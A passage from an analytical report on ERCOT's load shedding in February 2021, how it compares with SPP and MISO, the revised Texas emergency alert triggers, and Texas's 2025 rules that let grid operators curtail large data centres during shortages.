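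The operators also could not be sure that an early cut would be brief. It was supposed to last half an hour, but later on Monday Austin Energy had no way to reconnect the customers it had cut off first. An earlier order would have changed which homes were stuck without power, though probably not how many.

A large order can also cut more power than intended. FERC and NERC note that the total cut usually exceeds the order because each utility makes sure to disconnect at least its share. The risk looks manageable in this case, however, because even the much larger cuts ordered around 2 a.m. raised frequency only to about 60.09 Hz.

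These are good reasons for not cutting before 1:20, but a much weaker defence of what ERCOT did in the next 25 minutes. By 1:33 frequency had fallen 0.045 Hz within a single minute, a clear warning on a grid with so little spare capacity, and ERCOT gave its next order 12 minutes later. Its operators followed the rules and saved the grid, but a larger first cut or an earlier second one would probably have saved it with a wider margin.

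Neither would have changed much in the days that followed. By Monday evening ERCOT needed 20,000 MW of cuts because plants were out, regardless of how the first hour had gone.

### Two neighbours in the same storm

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), north of Texas, and the southern area of the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), to the east, went through the same alert levels that week but cut off far fewer customers. The table uses FERC and NERC's figures and counts only cuts made under EEA 3.

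| | ERCOT | SPP | MISO South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of installed capacity out at the worst point | 38.8% | 33.2% | 40.2% |
| Imports | 1,220 MW at most | Up to 6,457 MW | Shared with SPP in flows of nearly 13,000 MW |
| Delay between first EEA 3 and first cut | None | 1 hour 56 minutes | None |
| Largest cut | 20,000 MW | 2,718 MW | 700 MW |
| Duration of cuts | About 70.5 hours | 4 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 41 minutes |

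SPP gave much clearer notice than ERCOT. At 9:27 a.m. on Sunday 14 February, it emailed utilities and plant operators that EEA 1 would begin at 5 a.m. the next day. That afternoon it told its utilities to ask the public to save electricity starting Monday. Six minutes before SPP's email, ERCOT had warned the PUC that an alert might be necessary.

The difference arose partly because the operators used different triggers. Under NERC's definition, an operator can declare EEA 1 when it is concerned about maintaining its reserves, so SPP could act on a forecast. ERCOT had tied EEA 1 to a measured reserve of 2,300 MW, and on Sunday night its reserves looked adequate until a couple of hours before the emergency.

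SPP's early notice had no obvious large effect. Demand on its grid still reached a winter record of 43,661 MW at 8:58 on Monday morning, after almost four hours of EEA 1 and EEA 2. Demand might have been higher without the appeals, but the peak figure doesn't show how much, if anything, they saved. In Texas, the first alert released 847 MW, and calling on it sooner would have offset about 25 minutes of plant losses.

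SPP moved through the levels more slowly than was possible in Texas. It declared EEA 2 at 7:22 a.m. and EEA 3 at 10:08 a.m., but did not disconnect anyone until 12:04 p.m., when it cut 610 MW for about an hour. By 2 p.m. it was back at EEA 2. On Tuesday morning it returned to EEA 3 and ordered two cuts of 1,359 MW, about half an hour apart, then restored everyone by 10:07 a.m. On Wednesday it went down to EEA 1, up to EEA 2 for the evening peak and down again before midnight.

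SPP had this time even though its plants were failing about as fast as those in Texas. It lost more than 3,000 MW between 6 and 8 a.m. on Monday, or roughly 3.4 percent of its peak demand per hour, while ERCOT lost about 3 percent of demand per hour overnight. But SPP belongs to the much larger Eastern Interconnection, where frequency stayed normal, so its control room could spend two hours at EEA 3 looking for more power before cutting off any customers.

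### How much the imports explain

SPP disconnected customers twice, each time just after losing scheduled imports from the east, and reconnected them once those imports returned. On Tuesday morning, MISO reduced SPP's imports by about 4,300 MW to protect an overloaded part of its own network, and SPP had to cut 2,718 MW of demand.

Without any imports at 8:30 on Monday morning, SPP would have been short of up to another 6,457 MW, about 15 percent of its record demand. Its largest actual cut was about 6 percent, while ERCOT's was 26 percent of what demand in Texas would have been without the blackouts. Imports therefore account for perhaps half of the gap between the two grids' cuts. ERCOT had also lost a larger share of its capacity, and the extreme forecast of demand was 14.3 percent too low in Texas, compared with 4.8 percent at SPP. Given these differences, better use of the alert levels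 can explain little of the gap.

MISO South is a clearer example of the same point, because it lost the largest share of its capacity and made the smallest cuts under EEA 3. On Tuesday afternoon two of its large units failed, and it drew more power from MISO's northern area than the 3,000 MW that an agreement with neighbouring operators allowed. At 5:50 p.m. MISO asked them to raise the limit to 3,700 MW. They studied the request and turned it down at 6:10 p.m. because it would have overloaded lines elsewhere. At 6:40 p.m. MISO declared EEA 3 and cut 700 MW, the same amount as the increase it had requested.

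The 700 MW figure understates what MISO's customers went through. On Monday and Tuesday, MISO also ordered about 2,000 MW of cuts, not all at the same time, because power lines were overloaded or at risk. Energy Emergency Alerts do not cover that problem. Plant failures, ice on the lines and the heavy flow of imports from the east all contributed to it. Although MISO's grid was well connected, some customers lost power so that others could receive it.

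Sharing warnings did help in one respect, as NERC had intended when it created the alerts. At 4:17 a.m. on Monday, MISO could have ordered a reduction in the power crossing its network to SPP, some of which SPP was passing on to Texas. Its operators held off because they knew that both neighbours were in trouble. PJM, the grid operator further east, shut down some wind plants to relieve the crowded lines, and MISO did not reduce the flows until 7:30 a.m., which gave its neighbours three more hours of imports.

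Texas benefited too, though only a little. SPP was sending Texas 815 MW on Monday until it began cutting off its own customers, and about 560 MW while it did so, a reduction equivalent to the demand of about 50,000 Texas homes. Argonne National Laboratory's *Feb. 2021 Electricity Blackouts and Natural Gas Shortages in Texas* (2021) therefore goes too far in stating that neither of ERCOT's neighbouring markets could supply emergency power, but it is right on the larger point that the links were far too small to cover a shortage of 20,000 MW.

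There is less reason to credit SPP and MISO with better drills. All three operators' load-shedding plans assumed much smaller emergencies. FERC and NERC describe the conditions as "beyond anything ever intended, studied, or trained for" and recommend that control-room staff across the industry practise large, rotating cuts on a simulator at least once a year. SPP and MISO never had to rotate outages for days, so the storm did not test whether they would have done it better than the Texas utilities.

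### The limits of an alert system

ERCOT's alert levels were most useful for giving its operators the authority to act. When the operators decided at 1:20 a.m. that customers had to be cut off, they needed nobody's permission, and each utility already knew its share of the cuts. Forty minutes later, ERCOT had ordered cuts of 10,500 MW, more than twice its largest previous cut. That speed was essential, though few emergency systems let an organisation do something so damaging so quickly.

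The levels gave much less guidance on how to use that authority. EEA 3 covered both a 1,000 MW cut lasting half an hour and a 20,000 MW cut lasting days. Its triggers set when operators could start cutting, but not how large a cut to order when plants were failing quickly, or how to share out a shortage that would last past morning.

FERC and NERC's recommendations on load shedding mostly concern which customers to disconnect. The two organizations want critical gas facilities protected from both manual and automatic cuts, and kept out of demand response. At least one Texas gas producer had signed up some of its sites as Load Resources. The sites produced little gas and used a lot of electricity, so the harm in that case may have been small. But the investigators saw data from only a sample of producers and thought others might have done the same.

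They also want utilities to keep the circuits reserved for automatic relays separate from those they cut by hand. If a utility has to cut relay circuits by hand, it should begin with the last of the three blocks, which is the least likely to be needed. In February 2021, ERCOT's operators told utilities several times to use the second block, which left a gap in the middle of the grid's automatic protection.

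Other recommendations would make the cuts more selective. Utilities could use remote-controlled switches to disconnect part of a circuit, or smart-meter data to find large customers who would barely notice an outage, such as a factory already closed for the storm. Programmes that switch off only certain home appliances could reduce demand without cutting off all of a household's power. These measures would have spread the hardship more fairly and perhaps saved lives.

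Acting earlier would not have made up for the missing power plants. By Monday evening, ERCOT had already called on the customers who had agreed to reduce their use, and doing so a day earlier would not have added any power at the peak of the shortage. Preparing plants for the cold could have added nearly 20,000 MW, about the size of ERCOT's largest cut, if the 67 percent reduction that FERC and NERC estimate is applied to the 29,680 MW that was frozen at noon on Monday.

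The real gain would have been smaller, because much of that capacity was wind turbines that would not have run at full output, and some of the gas plants would have had no fuel even after thawing. But even half of that capacity would have reduced the largest cut to about 10,000 MW, low enough for utilities to give most customers power in regular turns.

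## How the ladder was rebuilt and tested, 2021 to 2026

Texas changed the alert levels in two steps. From December 2021, ERCOT could use some demand response before it declared an alert. It then raised the reserve triggers for all three levels. The PUC approved the new triggers on 12 October 2023 and they took effect on 1 November, according to ERCOT's *Related to NPRR1176, Update to EEA Trigger Levels* (2023). The table compares the February 2021 rules with those in ERCOT's *2026 Energy Emergency Alert Overview* (2026), with details from its protocols and operating guides.

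| | February 2021 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Reserves below 2,500 MW | Below 3,000 MW |
| EEA 1 | Below 2,300 MW | Below 2,500 MW |
| EEA 2 | Below 1,750 MW, or frequency below 59.91 Hz for 15 minutes | Below 2,000 MW, or the same frequency rule |
| EEA 3 | Below 1,430 MW | Below 1,500 MW, or frequency below 59.8 Hz for any length of time |
| Reserve level at which ERCOT must cut customers off | 1,000 MW, if it expects no recovery within 30 minutes | 1,500 MW |
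| Emergency Response Service | From EEA 1 | Before any alert, once reserves are below 3,000 MW |
| Voltage reduction | From EEA 2 | Before any alert, with conditions |
| Automatic relays | Three steps, to 5, 15 and 25 percent of load | Five steps of 5 percent each |

The frequency rule for EEA 2 did not change. The American Public Power Association's *ERCOT Updates Minimum Operating Reserves for Emergency Conditions* and EnergyNow (2023) say the rule's period was cut from 30 minutes to 15, but ERCOT's August 2023 chart already listed 15 minutes.

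### Cutting customers off sooner

The biggest change is to the last step. ERCOT must now declare EEA 3 when it cannot keep reserves above 1,500 MW, and cut enough load to get back to that level within 30 minutes. Previously, it could wait until reserves fell to 1,000 MW before disconnecting anyone.

ERCOT based the 1,500 MW minimum on simulations with 200 gigawatt-seconds of energy stored in the grid's spinning machines. During the 2021 emergency, when the grid nearly failed, the stored energy never fell below 254 gigawatt-seconds, so the new minimum allows for a grid that is easier to disturb than it was then.

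The rule also removes a choice that operators had on 15 February, when, under pressure, they left reserves low for hours rather than disconnect more homes. It would have required them to cut up to about 500 MW more.

The first alert now comes earlier, but reserves fall by only 1,000 MW between that alert and the first cuts, down from 1,300 MW. ERCOT spaced the levels 500 MW apart and expects this to leave about 15 minutes between them in most cases. That implies reserves falling by 2,000 MW an hour, about the rate at which plants failed in the hours before the 2021 cuts. At that rate, operators would have 30 minutes between the first alert and the order to disconnect customers, compared with 39 minutes under the old triggers.

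On 15 February 2021 the new triggers would have changed the timing only modestly. If reserves fell steadily between the readings at 12:15 and 1:07 a.m., they passed 2,000 MW at about 12:43, so EEA 2 would have come about 24 minutes sooner, and EEA 3 a few minutes sooner at most. At 1:18 the rule would have required ERCOT to raise reserves by 123 MW, from 1,377 to 1,500 MW. Two minutes later ERCOT ordered a cut of 1,000 MW, which was still too little. The new rule still doesn't specify how much operators should add to a cut to cover plants that will fail while utilities are opening circuits.

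The 59.8 Hz trigger would not have helped that night either, because ERCOT had been at EEA 3 for about 25 minutes when frequency fell that low. The trigger is useful in a fast shortage, when reserve figures may still look adequate. ERCOT's protocols once had the same trigger, but in an earlier revision ERCOT replaced it with 59.91 Hz and a long wait to match a NERC standard.

The public overview simplifies this rule. The protocol text specifies "steady-state" frequency, which excludes a dip of a few seconds after a plant trips. Under the protocol, ERCOT "may" declare EEA 3, so operators can try other measures first.

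Higher triggers should mean more alerts, since some dips in reserves that would once have stopped just short of a level will now reach it. The increase is probably small. ERCOT (2023) lists twelve notices to the market in September 2023, one of the tightest months since the storm, and only one was for reserves below 3,000 MW.

### Measures that no longer wait for an alert

In 2021, the main step EEA 1 allowed ERCOT to take was to call on Emergency Response Service customers, who had up to 30 minutes to respond. If reserves fell by 2,000 MW an hour, they would now drop from the first trigger to the third in the same 30 minutes, so customers called at EEA 1 would finish responding just as ERCOT had to start cutting power to others. Calling on them when reserves fall to 3,000 MW gives them 15 more minutes.

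This needed an exception from the regulator, because state rules allowed the service only during an alert. The PUC granted one in October 2021, and ERCOT rewrote its protocols in time for the winter. ERCOT's *Related to NPRR1106, Deployment of Emergency Response Service (ERS) Prior to Declaration* (2021) dates the change to 17 December 2021. Operators may now call on these customers if reserves are below 3,000 MW and would stay there for 30 minutes even after the slower reserve plants have started. As of March 2025, the state rule, the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) Emergency Response Service (ERS)*, covers an "actual or anticipated" alert.

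In a long emergency, using these customers early can leave ERCOT without them later. Once ERCOT releases them, they have up to ten hours to get ready again. If it releases them at 10 p.m., after a winter evening peak, they may not be available again until 8 a.m., when demand is near its morning peak.

Voltage reduction was more contentious. ERCOT's revision lets operators order it before an alert if it could help avoid one and they do not expect to need it later to reduce load shedding. Some companies objected that early use would distort prices and could damage equipment. Others doubted that it would save much power. City-owned utilities worried about the effect on their own demand response programmes. Utilities may limit or refuse voltage reduction if they judge it would harm reliability, and no company has to invest in it.

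ERCOT's estimates of how much voltage reduction can provide have varied widely. They were 100–200 MW in May 2021, 573 MW in a December 2025 bulletin (ERCOT, 2025), and 1,200–1,300 MW in the 2026 overview a month later.

The measures that the 2026 overview lists at the first two levels add up to at most about 6,000 MW, up from 4,662 MW in 2021 but still less than a third of that year's largest cut. However, the overview lists the extra capacity available in an emergency as about 2,500 MW. That roughly matches the customer measures at EEA 2 alone, so ERCOT seems to leave out imports and plants that can switch from another grid.

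ERCOT has also tried to make the measures quicker to use. To call on customers who provide demand response, it sends an electronic message and then telephones the companies that represent them. The customers' response time starts only after the call. In July 2024 a committee at ERCOT recommended dropping the call, a change estimated to cost no more than $20,000.

A more expensive change was the ERCOT Contingency Reserve Service, a new class of reserve introduced in 2023. Du describes it in *ERCOT Contingency Reserve Service (ECRS)* as capacity that can run for two hours, which ERCOT can use to restore frequency or avoid an alert. The independent market monitor estimated that the service probably raised the value of energy in the real-time market by at least $8 billion, according to RTO Insider's *NPRR1186*. Capacity held in reserve cannot also be sold as ordinary energy, which tends to raise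 prices.

### Relays that act before the nine-minute countdown

In May 2021 the Lower Colorado River Authority (LCRA), a public utility in central Texas, proposed an additional "anti-stall" step at 59.5 Hz. ERCOT lists the proposal as approved. Relays at that setting could disconnect customers before the countdown at the power plants begins.

The extra step is the most direct answer to what nearly happened on 15 February, but ERCOT's rule only allows transmission operators to provide it and doesn't require them to. The rule had still not been implemented in March 2024, almost three years after LCRA proposed it.

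The ordinary relays changed that month, on 11 March. ERCOT's *Summary of Nodal Operating Guide Revisions* (2024) describes five steps of 5 percent each in place of the previous three, with a minimum delay of a tenth of a second. On a grid with 60,000 MW of demand, each step disconnects 3,000 MW. Under the old rules, the second and third steps each disconnected 6,000 MW, which could push frequency too high if the shortage was smaller than that. The new second step also acts sooner when frequency falls, at 59.1 Hz instead of 58.9 Hz.

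NERC's *Emergency Operations* (EOP-011-4), the current version of the national alert standard, addresses the way utilities used relay circuits for manual cuts in 2021. Utilities' plans must minimize the overlap between manual and automatic circuits, and use relay circuits for manual cuts only when conditions warrant it. They must also identify critical gas facilities and give them priority. Grid operators' plans must keep those facilities out of demand response in extreme cold, so they can no longer sign up to switch off in a cold-weather emergency, as gas producers previously could.

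According to Texas RE, the standard took effect on 1 October 2024 for manual load shedding, but utilities have until 1 April 2027 to comply with the parts on automatic relays. Smaller distribution companies that help carry out cuts have 30 months after their transmission operator notifies them.

### Winter rules, drills and public warnings

Texas acted faster than the national regulators on winter preparation. Senate Bill 3, signed in June 2021, gave legal force to much of what inquiries had recommended since 1989. The law required the PUC to set winter standards for power plants and transmission companies, and ERCOT to inspect their facilities. The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates oil and gas, had to do the same for gas facilities that the state mapped as part of the electricity supply chain. Fines can reach $1 million a day for each violation.

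The PUC adopted its first winter rule in October 2021 and a fuller one in September 2022. The Railroad Commission did not adopt its rule until August 2022, so gas companies had no binding standard in the first winter after the storm.

The law also made gas facilities critical customers. This protects the fuel supply, but when utilities keep circuits on for gas compressors, they have fewer circuits to rotate outages among, so customers on the remaining circuits lose power for longer.

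Senate Bill 3 requires the PUC and ERCOT to hold load-shedding exercises at least twice a year, once in summer and once in winter. ERCOT also trains operators separately. Its *OTWG August 2024 Minutes* (2025) lists a three-hour winter workshop on load shedding for 5 December 2024. Participants in such sessions can practise the first hour of an emergency well, but it is much harder to rehearse three days of rotating outages with frozen equipment and exhausted staff.

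The national standard for generators in cold weather, EOP-012, took longer. FERC approved the first two versions but each time ordered NERC to tighten the criteria for exempting owners. The third version took effect on 1 October 2025. Owners must prepare existing units to run at an "extreme cold weather temperature" and correct the cause when a unit freezes at or above it.

A site has fallen below that temperature in only 0.2 percent of winter hours since 2000. A winter from December to February has about 2,160 hours, so on average about four hours a year are colder. A single severe storm can account for many of these hours, and a plant that meets the standard could still freeze during the worst nights of a storm like that of 2021.

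ERCOT also warns the public earlier than it did in 2021. Its Texas Advisory and Notification System, which began in May 2023, has three kinds of notice. A Weather Watch gives three to five days' warning of high demand. ERCOT uses a Voluntary Conservation Notice to ask people to use less electricity, and a Conservation Appeal to ask more urgently and extend the request to government offices. It issues all three in English and Spanish.

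### December 2022

The first serious winter test came on 23 December 2022. Demand reached 74,525 MW, a winter record at the time and only 3 percent below what ERCOT's customers would have used at the peak of the 2021 storm without the blackouts. ERCOT's forecasts were thousands of megawatts too low. ERCOT obtained a federal order that would have let plants exceed their emission limits, but it declared no alert and did not cut off any customers.

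Utilities in the Southeast fared worse. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, ordered rotating outages for the first time in its 90-year history. Duke Energy cut off about 500,000 customers in the Carolinas on the morning of 24 December. Duke's software for rotating the outages failed, and staff had to reconnect circuits by hand, so some customers were without power much longer than planned. FERC and NERC put the largest simultaneous cut in the region at 5,400 MW.

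All these utilities belong to the Eastern Interconnection and could import far more power than Texas can. The storm also reached their neighbours, and outside power became scarce when they needed it.

When ERCOT did better, Texas's own winter rules were in force and ERCOT could use demand response before an alert. The cold was also much shorter than in 2021. The new alert triggers and the national cold-weather rules cannot explain the improvement. The triggers did not exist yet, and the first of the national rules did not take effect until 1 April 2023, according to Texas RE.

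### The alert of 6 September 2023

ERCOT issued its first alert after the storm on 6 September 2023, during a heat wave. On several evenings in August, it had released between 700 and 1,000 MW of reserves for just under an hour to meet demand after sunset, but on 6 September releasing reserves was not enough.

The table combines times from the American Public Power Association's (2023) summary of ERCOT's report to the PUC with records from ERCOT, the trade magazine *POWER*, and Bennitt's *ERCOT South Wind Contributed to EEA2 Event* (2023).

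| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:55 | ERCOT appeals to the public to save electricity |
| 6:59 | ERCOT releases 1,100 MW of reserves to serve demand |
| 7:10–7:25 | Frequency falls from 60 to 59.77 Hz |
| 7:20 | 80 MW of fast reserve responds automatically |
| 7:23 | ERCOT orders off 1,099 MW of Load Resources |
| 7:25 | ERCOT declares EEA 2 without passing through EEA 1 |
| 7:37 | Frequency is back at 60 Hz |
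| 7:40 | Reserves reach their lowest point, about 2,100 MW |
| 8:27 | ERCOT moves down to EEA 1 |
| 8:37 | The emergency ends |

Demand had peaked at 82,705 MW, a record for September, and was still high as solar output fell. The sun also set about half an hour earlier than in early August, which brought the loss of solar power closer to peak demand. Wind was weak in most of the state but strong in the south, where a major transmission line could not safely carry all the power north. During the shortage, ERCOT therefore had to order southern plants to reduce output by 1,590 MW.

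Commentators initially disagreed about the cause. POWER reports that the energy analyst Doug Lewin thought a large power plant had probably tripped, while a trade group for generators denied it. ERCOT's account supports the trade group, since ERCOT found fewer forced outages than on the preceding days. The frequency data also support it, because a large plant failure pulls frequency down within seconds and this decline took a quarter of an hour.

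Neither of the published triggers for EEA 2 appears to have been met. When ERCOT declared the alert, its website showed reserves of 2,388 MW, well above the 1,750 MW trigger for EEA 2 and even above the trigger for EEA 1. Frequency was 60 Hz at 7:10, so it cannot have been below 59.91 Hz for 15 minutes by 7:25. ERCOT's chart gave operators some discretion over levels, which they needed because the rules did not let them use Load Resources until EEA 2. ERCOT (2023) cites access to such reserves as a reason for the declaration.

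The episode showed the same weakness in the reserve figure as the night of 15 February. Load Resources count towards reserves, but they disconnect automatically only when frequency falls to 59.7 Hz, and it stopped falling just above that. If the 2,388 MW figure still included them, close to half the reported reserve did nothing to stop the decline until ERCOT ordered those loads to disconnect.

ERCOT had proposed the new triggers months earlier, and they took effect eight weeks after this alert. Under them, reserves of 2,388 MW would have required EEA 1, and a frequency of 59.77 Hz would have allowed the operator to declare EEA 3. An operator who treated the public overview as an instruction could have cut power to homes in an emergency that industrial customers and other measures resolved in 12 minutes. The word "may" in the protocol is therefore useful, although the operator has very little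 time to decide.

The next day ERCOT asked the US Department of Energy to let some plants run at full output regardless of environmental limits (Federal Register, 2023). The department agreed. Reserves stayed above 3,600 MW that evening.

### The winters since

Demand reached another winter record, 78,349 MW, on 16 January 2024. ERCOT asked the public to save power that morning and the morning before, but did not declare an alert. In February 2025 winter demand passed 80,000 MW for the first time, and ERCOT again did not declare an alert.

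ERCOT ordered no rotating outages in the winter storm of late January 2026 either. Ice did much of the damage by bringing down local lines, especially further east. An alert level cannot prevent these outages, because the power is available but cannot reach the customer.

### Why ERCOT has not cut customers off since 2021

The new triggers did little to help ERCOT through this period, because they were introduced after the storm of December 2022 and the alert of September 2023, and ERCOT got through the later winter peaks without reaching them. The earlier use of demand response may have helped more. On 6 September 2023, ERCOT called on Emergency Response Service and voltage reduction before it declared EEA 2, and frequency might have fallen further without them.

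Batteries also helped that evening. They are particularly well suited to a shortage that comes after sunset and lasts about an hour. Lewin wrote that they set an output record when the grid most needed them, "almost certainly preventing rolling outages". That is plausible, since frequency was within 0.1 Hz of the level at which Load Resources trip automatically, but nobody has published a simulation of the evening without the batteries.

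Batteries would do much less in a long freeze. Enel, one of the larger owners in Texas, had 520 MW of batteries in September 2023 that could store 780 megawatt-hours, enough for an hour and a half at full output. At that ratio, covering a shortage of 10,000 MW for a day without recharging would take 160,000 MW of batteries. Recharging them would draw power from a grid already short of it, and batteries normally have to stop charging during EEA 3. Mondaq describes a 2022 proposal to let ERCOT decide when they may charge in a long emergency.

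Solar power is less useful in winter, when demand often peaks before sunrise or after sunset, but it can still save gas and stored energy for those hours. Batteries and solar probably explain a good part of ERCOT's improvement on summer evenings and a smaller part of its record in winter.

Among the deliberate changes, better-prepared plants are the most convincing explanation for ERCOT's better winter performance since 2021. Frozen equipment was the largest cause of the 2021 shortage, and Texas's rules address it directly. Low demand cannot explain the improvement, because ERCOT has since met higher winter demand than it would have faced in 2021 without the blackouts. That comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, though, because the state now has more homes and businesses and reaches the same demand in milder weather.

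It is hard to judge how well the rules work, mainly because no later freeze has combined the depth, length and statewide reach of the one in February 2021. Milder weather alone could explain much of the record since then. The gas supply is the greatest uncertainty, because a well-insulated power plant still needs fuel and no storm since has strained Texas gas production for as long.

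## Data centres as the first customers to be cut, 2024 to 2026

The alert levels that ERCOT rebuilt after 2021 still end with utilities disconnecting circuits that serve homes. The growth of data centres has given operators another choice. Many new data centres run artificial intelligence (AI), and a single site can draw 75 MW or more. ERCOT estimated in 2026 that one megawatt supplies 250 Texas homes at peak hours, so 75 MW would supply 18,750. Disconnecting a site of that size helps the grid as much as disconnecting fifteen ordinary 5 MW circuits, without cutting off anyone's heating.

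In 2025 Texas passed a law that lets ERCOT call on some data centres to draw less power from the grid before it cuts off homes. But data centres also pose a new danger, because thousands of megawatts of their demand can drop off the grid at once without an order.

### What Senate Bill 6 requires

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* created three powers, which cover different sites and apply at different stages.

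| Power | Sites covered | When it applies | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to run backup generators or reduce demand | New or expanded sites above 75 MW, with generators for at least half their demand | Before or during an alert, after ERCOT has used its market services | "Reasonable notice" |
| Disconnection during load shedding | Sites that connect at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025, except critical industrial and gas facilities | While utilities are cutting firm load | None specified |
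| Paid reduction | Volunteers with demand of at least 75 MW | When ERCOT expects an emergency | At least 24 hours |

The backup-generator power is the one that can spare homes, because ERCOT may use it before ordering any load shedding. But a large site with few or no generators can stay connected until load shedding begins.

ERCOT must use its market services before it orders data centres to cut their demand, but it can hold back the services that respond automatically to frequency. At 1:11 a.m. on 15 February 2021, ERCOT had to use 423 MW of its automatic reserve. Six data centres of 75 MW each could have cut demand by 450 MW and left that reserve intact.

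The load-shedding rule has no 75 MW minimum. The law firm Butler Snow likewise interprets it as covering all new non-critical sites at transmission voltage in its summary, *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*. Before a site connects, the utility must have equipment in place to disconnect it. Utilities normally avoid cutting customers at this voltage, so the rule lets them shed load they would otherwise have left connected, but it doesn't require them to cut data centres before homes.

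Data centres already connected at the end of 2025 have no new duty to disconnect, although one that expands beyond the threshold can become subject to the backup-generator provision. They can volunteer for the paid service, and utilities can still cut their power under the ordinary rules.

The paid service would have come too late for the first night of the 2021 emergency. If ERCOT had called on volunteers when it warned the PUC on the morning of 14 February, their 24-hour notice period would have ended eight hours after the first cuts. They could still have helped for the remaining two and a half days.

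When ERCOT adjusts prices, it must count orders made under its backup-generator authority as load shedding. This should help prevent prices from falling during cuts, as they did on 15 February 2021. The law does not excuse sites from emission limits, so a data centre whose permit restricts its generators may have to reduce demand instead.

Texas lawmakers wrote these powers to protect the grid, not to restrain AI systems. ERCOT can use them only during an electricity shortage or when it expects one. A site that trains AI models has the same duties as a cryptocurrency mine of the same size, and a data centre with enough generators can comply without shutting down any computers.

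### The Texas rules and the objections to them

The Public Utility Commission of Texas has to turn the law into detailed rules, and it has adopted one for new data centres that share a site with an existing power plant. ERCOT has 120 days to study each arrangement, and the commission then has 60 days to approve it, reject it or set conditions.

On 12 March 2026 the commission voted to publish a draft of the broader rule for new sites of 75 MW or more (Boldt, *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*, 2026). The draft includes the backup-generator power (Mondaq, *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*). The law firm Lloyd Gosselink expected a final rule by July 2026 (*Now What?*), but it is unclear whether the commission met that date. In June the commission approved a new ERCOT process for evaluating large sites' requests to connect (Public Utility Commission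 of Texas, *PUCT approves new ERCOT process to manage electricity requests from data centers*, 2026).

The commission applied the law to a shared site in an early case involving Crusoe, a data-centre company that wanted to connect a second block of demand beside the Goodnight wind farm. White & Case, a law firm, reports that Crusoe must fully disconnect this block if ERCOT instructs it to during a transmission emergency, and will not be paid for doing so. The wind farm must then make all its available output accessible to the grid.

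At the companies' request, the commission added a requirement that ERCOT give at least 60 minutes' notice "when practicable". In February 2021, 65 minutes passed between the first alert and the third. If ERCOT had given notice at the first alert, a site that took the full hour to disconnect would have left the grid five minutes before the first order to cut off homes.

Opponents argued that the extra curtailment was unnecessary because the wind farm had already accepted a reliability condition. According to Utility Dive, the commissioners replied that if the second block stayed online while the first was off, less generation would be available to the grid in an emergency. Their reply is sound, since power the wind farm sends to the second block cannot also serve homes.

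Ensign, another party to the case, objected that the order barred Crusoe from earning money in demand response programmes. The commission kept the ban, which costs Crusoe revenue but prevents ERCOT from counting the same megawatts twice, once as a paid reduction and once as a compulsory one.

A trade group for power producers and the gas company BKV warned that such conditions could discourage companies from building data centres beside power plants. The commission's staff replied that neither had standing in the case, and the final order did not address their argument.

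### How many megawatts data centres could supply

Disconnecting new data centres in an emergency removes only the demand they added. If Texas gained 10,000 MW of data centres and no new power plants, a storm like that of 2021 would leave the grid 30,000 MW short. Disconnecting all the new sites would reduce the shortage to 20,000 MW, the amount cut in 2021.

The new sites could help other customers if power plants were built along with them. At the worst point in 2021, ERCOT had lost 38.8 percent of its installed capacity. Suppose the new plants match the data centres' demand and fail at the same rate. The 61.2 percent still running could then supply other customers once the data centres were off the grid:

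cut left for other customers = 20,000 − 0.612 × data-centre demand

It is uncertain how much demand the law will cover in Texas, because many proposed sites may never open. The table therefore uses two figures from PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from the Midwest to the mid-Atlantic. The first, 3,800 MW, is roughly the load that data centres in Virginia dropped at once in July 2026. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) gives the second, reporting that PJM expects data centres to add 30,000 MW to peak demand between 2024 and 2030. The last column is based on half-hour outages and the 26,323 MW of load that utilities said they could rotate.

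| New data-centre demand, all of it cut (MW) | Cut left for other customers (MW) | Time with power between outages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 9 minutes |
| 3,800 | 17,700 | 15 minutes |
| 10,000 | 13,900 | 27 minutes |
| 30,000 | 1,600 | About 7 hours 30 minutes |

The 30,000 MW case would nearly end the outages for other customers, but it would require new demand equal to more than a third of ERCOT's 2023 record peak demand, and enough new power plants to supply it. The smaller cases would help, but utilities would still struggle to rotate outages quickly enough.

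The result also depends heavily on how much of the new demand ERCOT can cut. If it could cut only half of 10,000 MW, other customers would face cuts of about 18,900 MW. If it could cut less than 38.8 percent, they would be worse off than in 2021, because the failed plants would leave a larger gap than disconnecting data centres could fill. The law's exemptions for existing sites and sites with few generators could therefore have a large effect on other customers' cuts.

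A data centre might also have trouble staying on backup power for the whole emergency. The 2021 cuts lasted 70.5 hours, and diesel generators may need refuelling in that time. The icy roads that kept crews from gas wells could also have delayed fuel trucks. A site that ran out of fuel would have to shut down its computers or ask to reconnect to a grid still short of power.

### When data centres disconnect themselves

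On 10 July 2024 a lightning arrester failed on a transmission line in Virginia. Automatic equipment tried several times to switch the line back on, causing six short circuits in 82 seconds. The grid's protection cleared each one within 66 milliseconds, as it should, but local voltage briefly fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. Data centres drawing about 1,500 MW then disconnected from the grid, although no utility had cut them off.

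NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains why so many data centres disconnected at once. They use batteries or flywheels to keep their computers running when voltage dips, and many return to grid power as soon as it recovers. But some have controls that also count the dips, and after three in a minute, a typical site of this kind switches to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW disconnected at that moment and stayed off for hours.

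Losing demand raises frequency, and it also raises voltage because less power flows through the lines. In 2024 neither rise was dangerous. Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and voltage at 7 percent above normal, and operators switched off equipment that had been supporting the voltage.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM reports that a mechanical failure on another Virginia line caused 2,970 MW of data centres to move to backup power. Voltage rose as they disconnected, which drove another 1,099 MW off the grid. Total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, the largest loss of its kind that PJM had experienced. Its operators brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes.

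A commentary in POWER Magazine argues that the 2024 loss happened because nobody had coordinated the line's reconnection attempts with the data centres' counters, not because the equipment was too sensitive. NERC's timings support that view. Poor coordination explains the 2026 event less well, since the first group disconnected after a single fault and a second group then reacted to the high voltage. A PJM official said the data centres in that event were "too sensitive" and were disconnecting too early.

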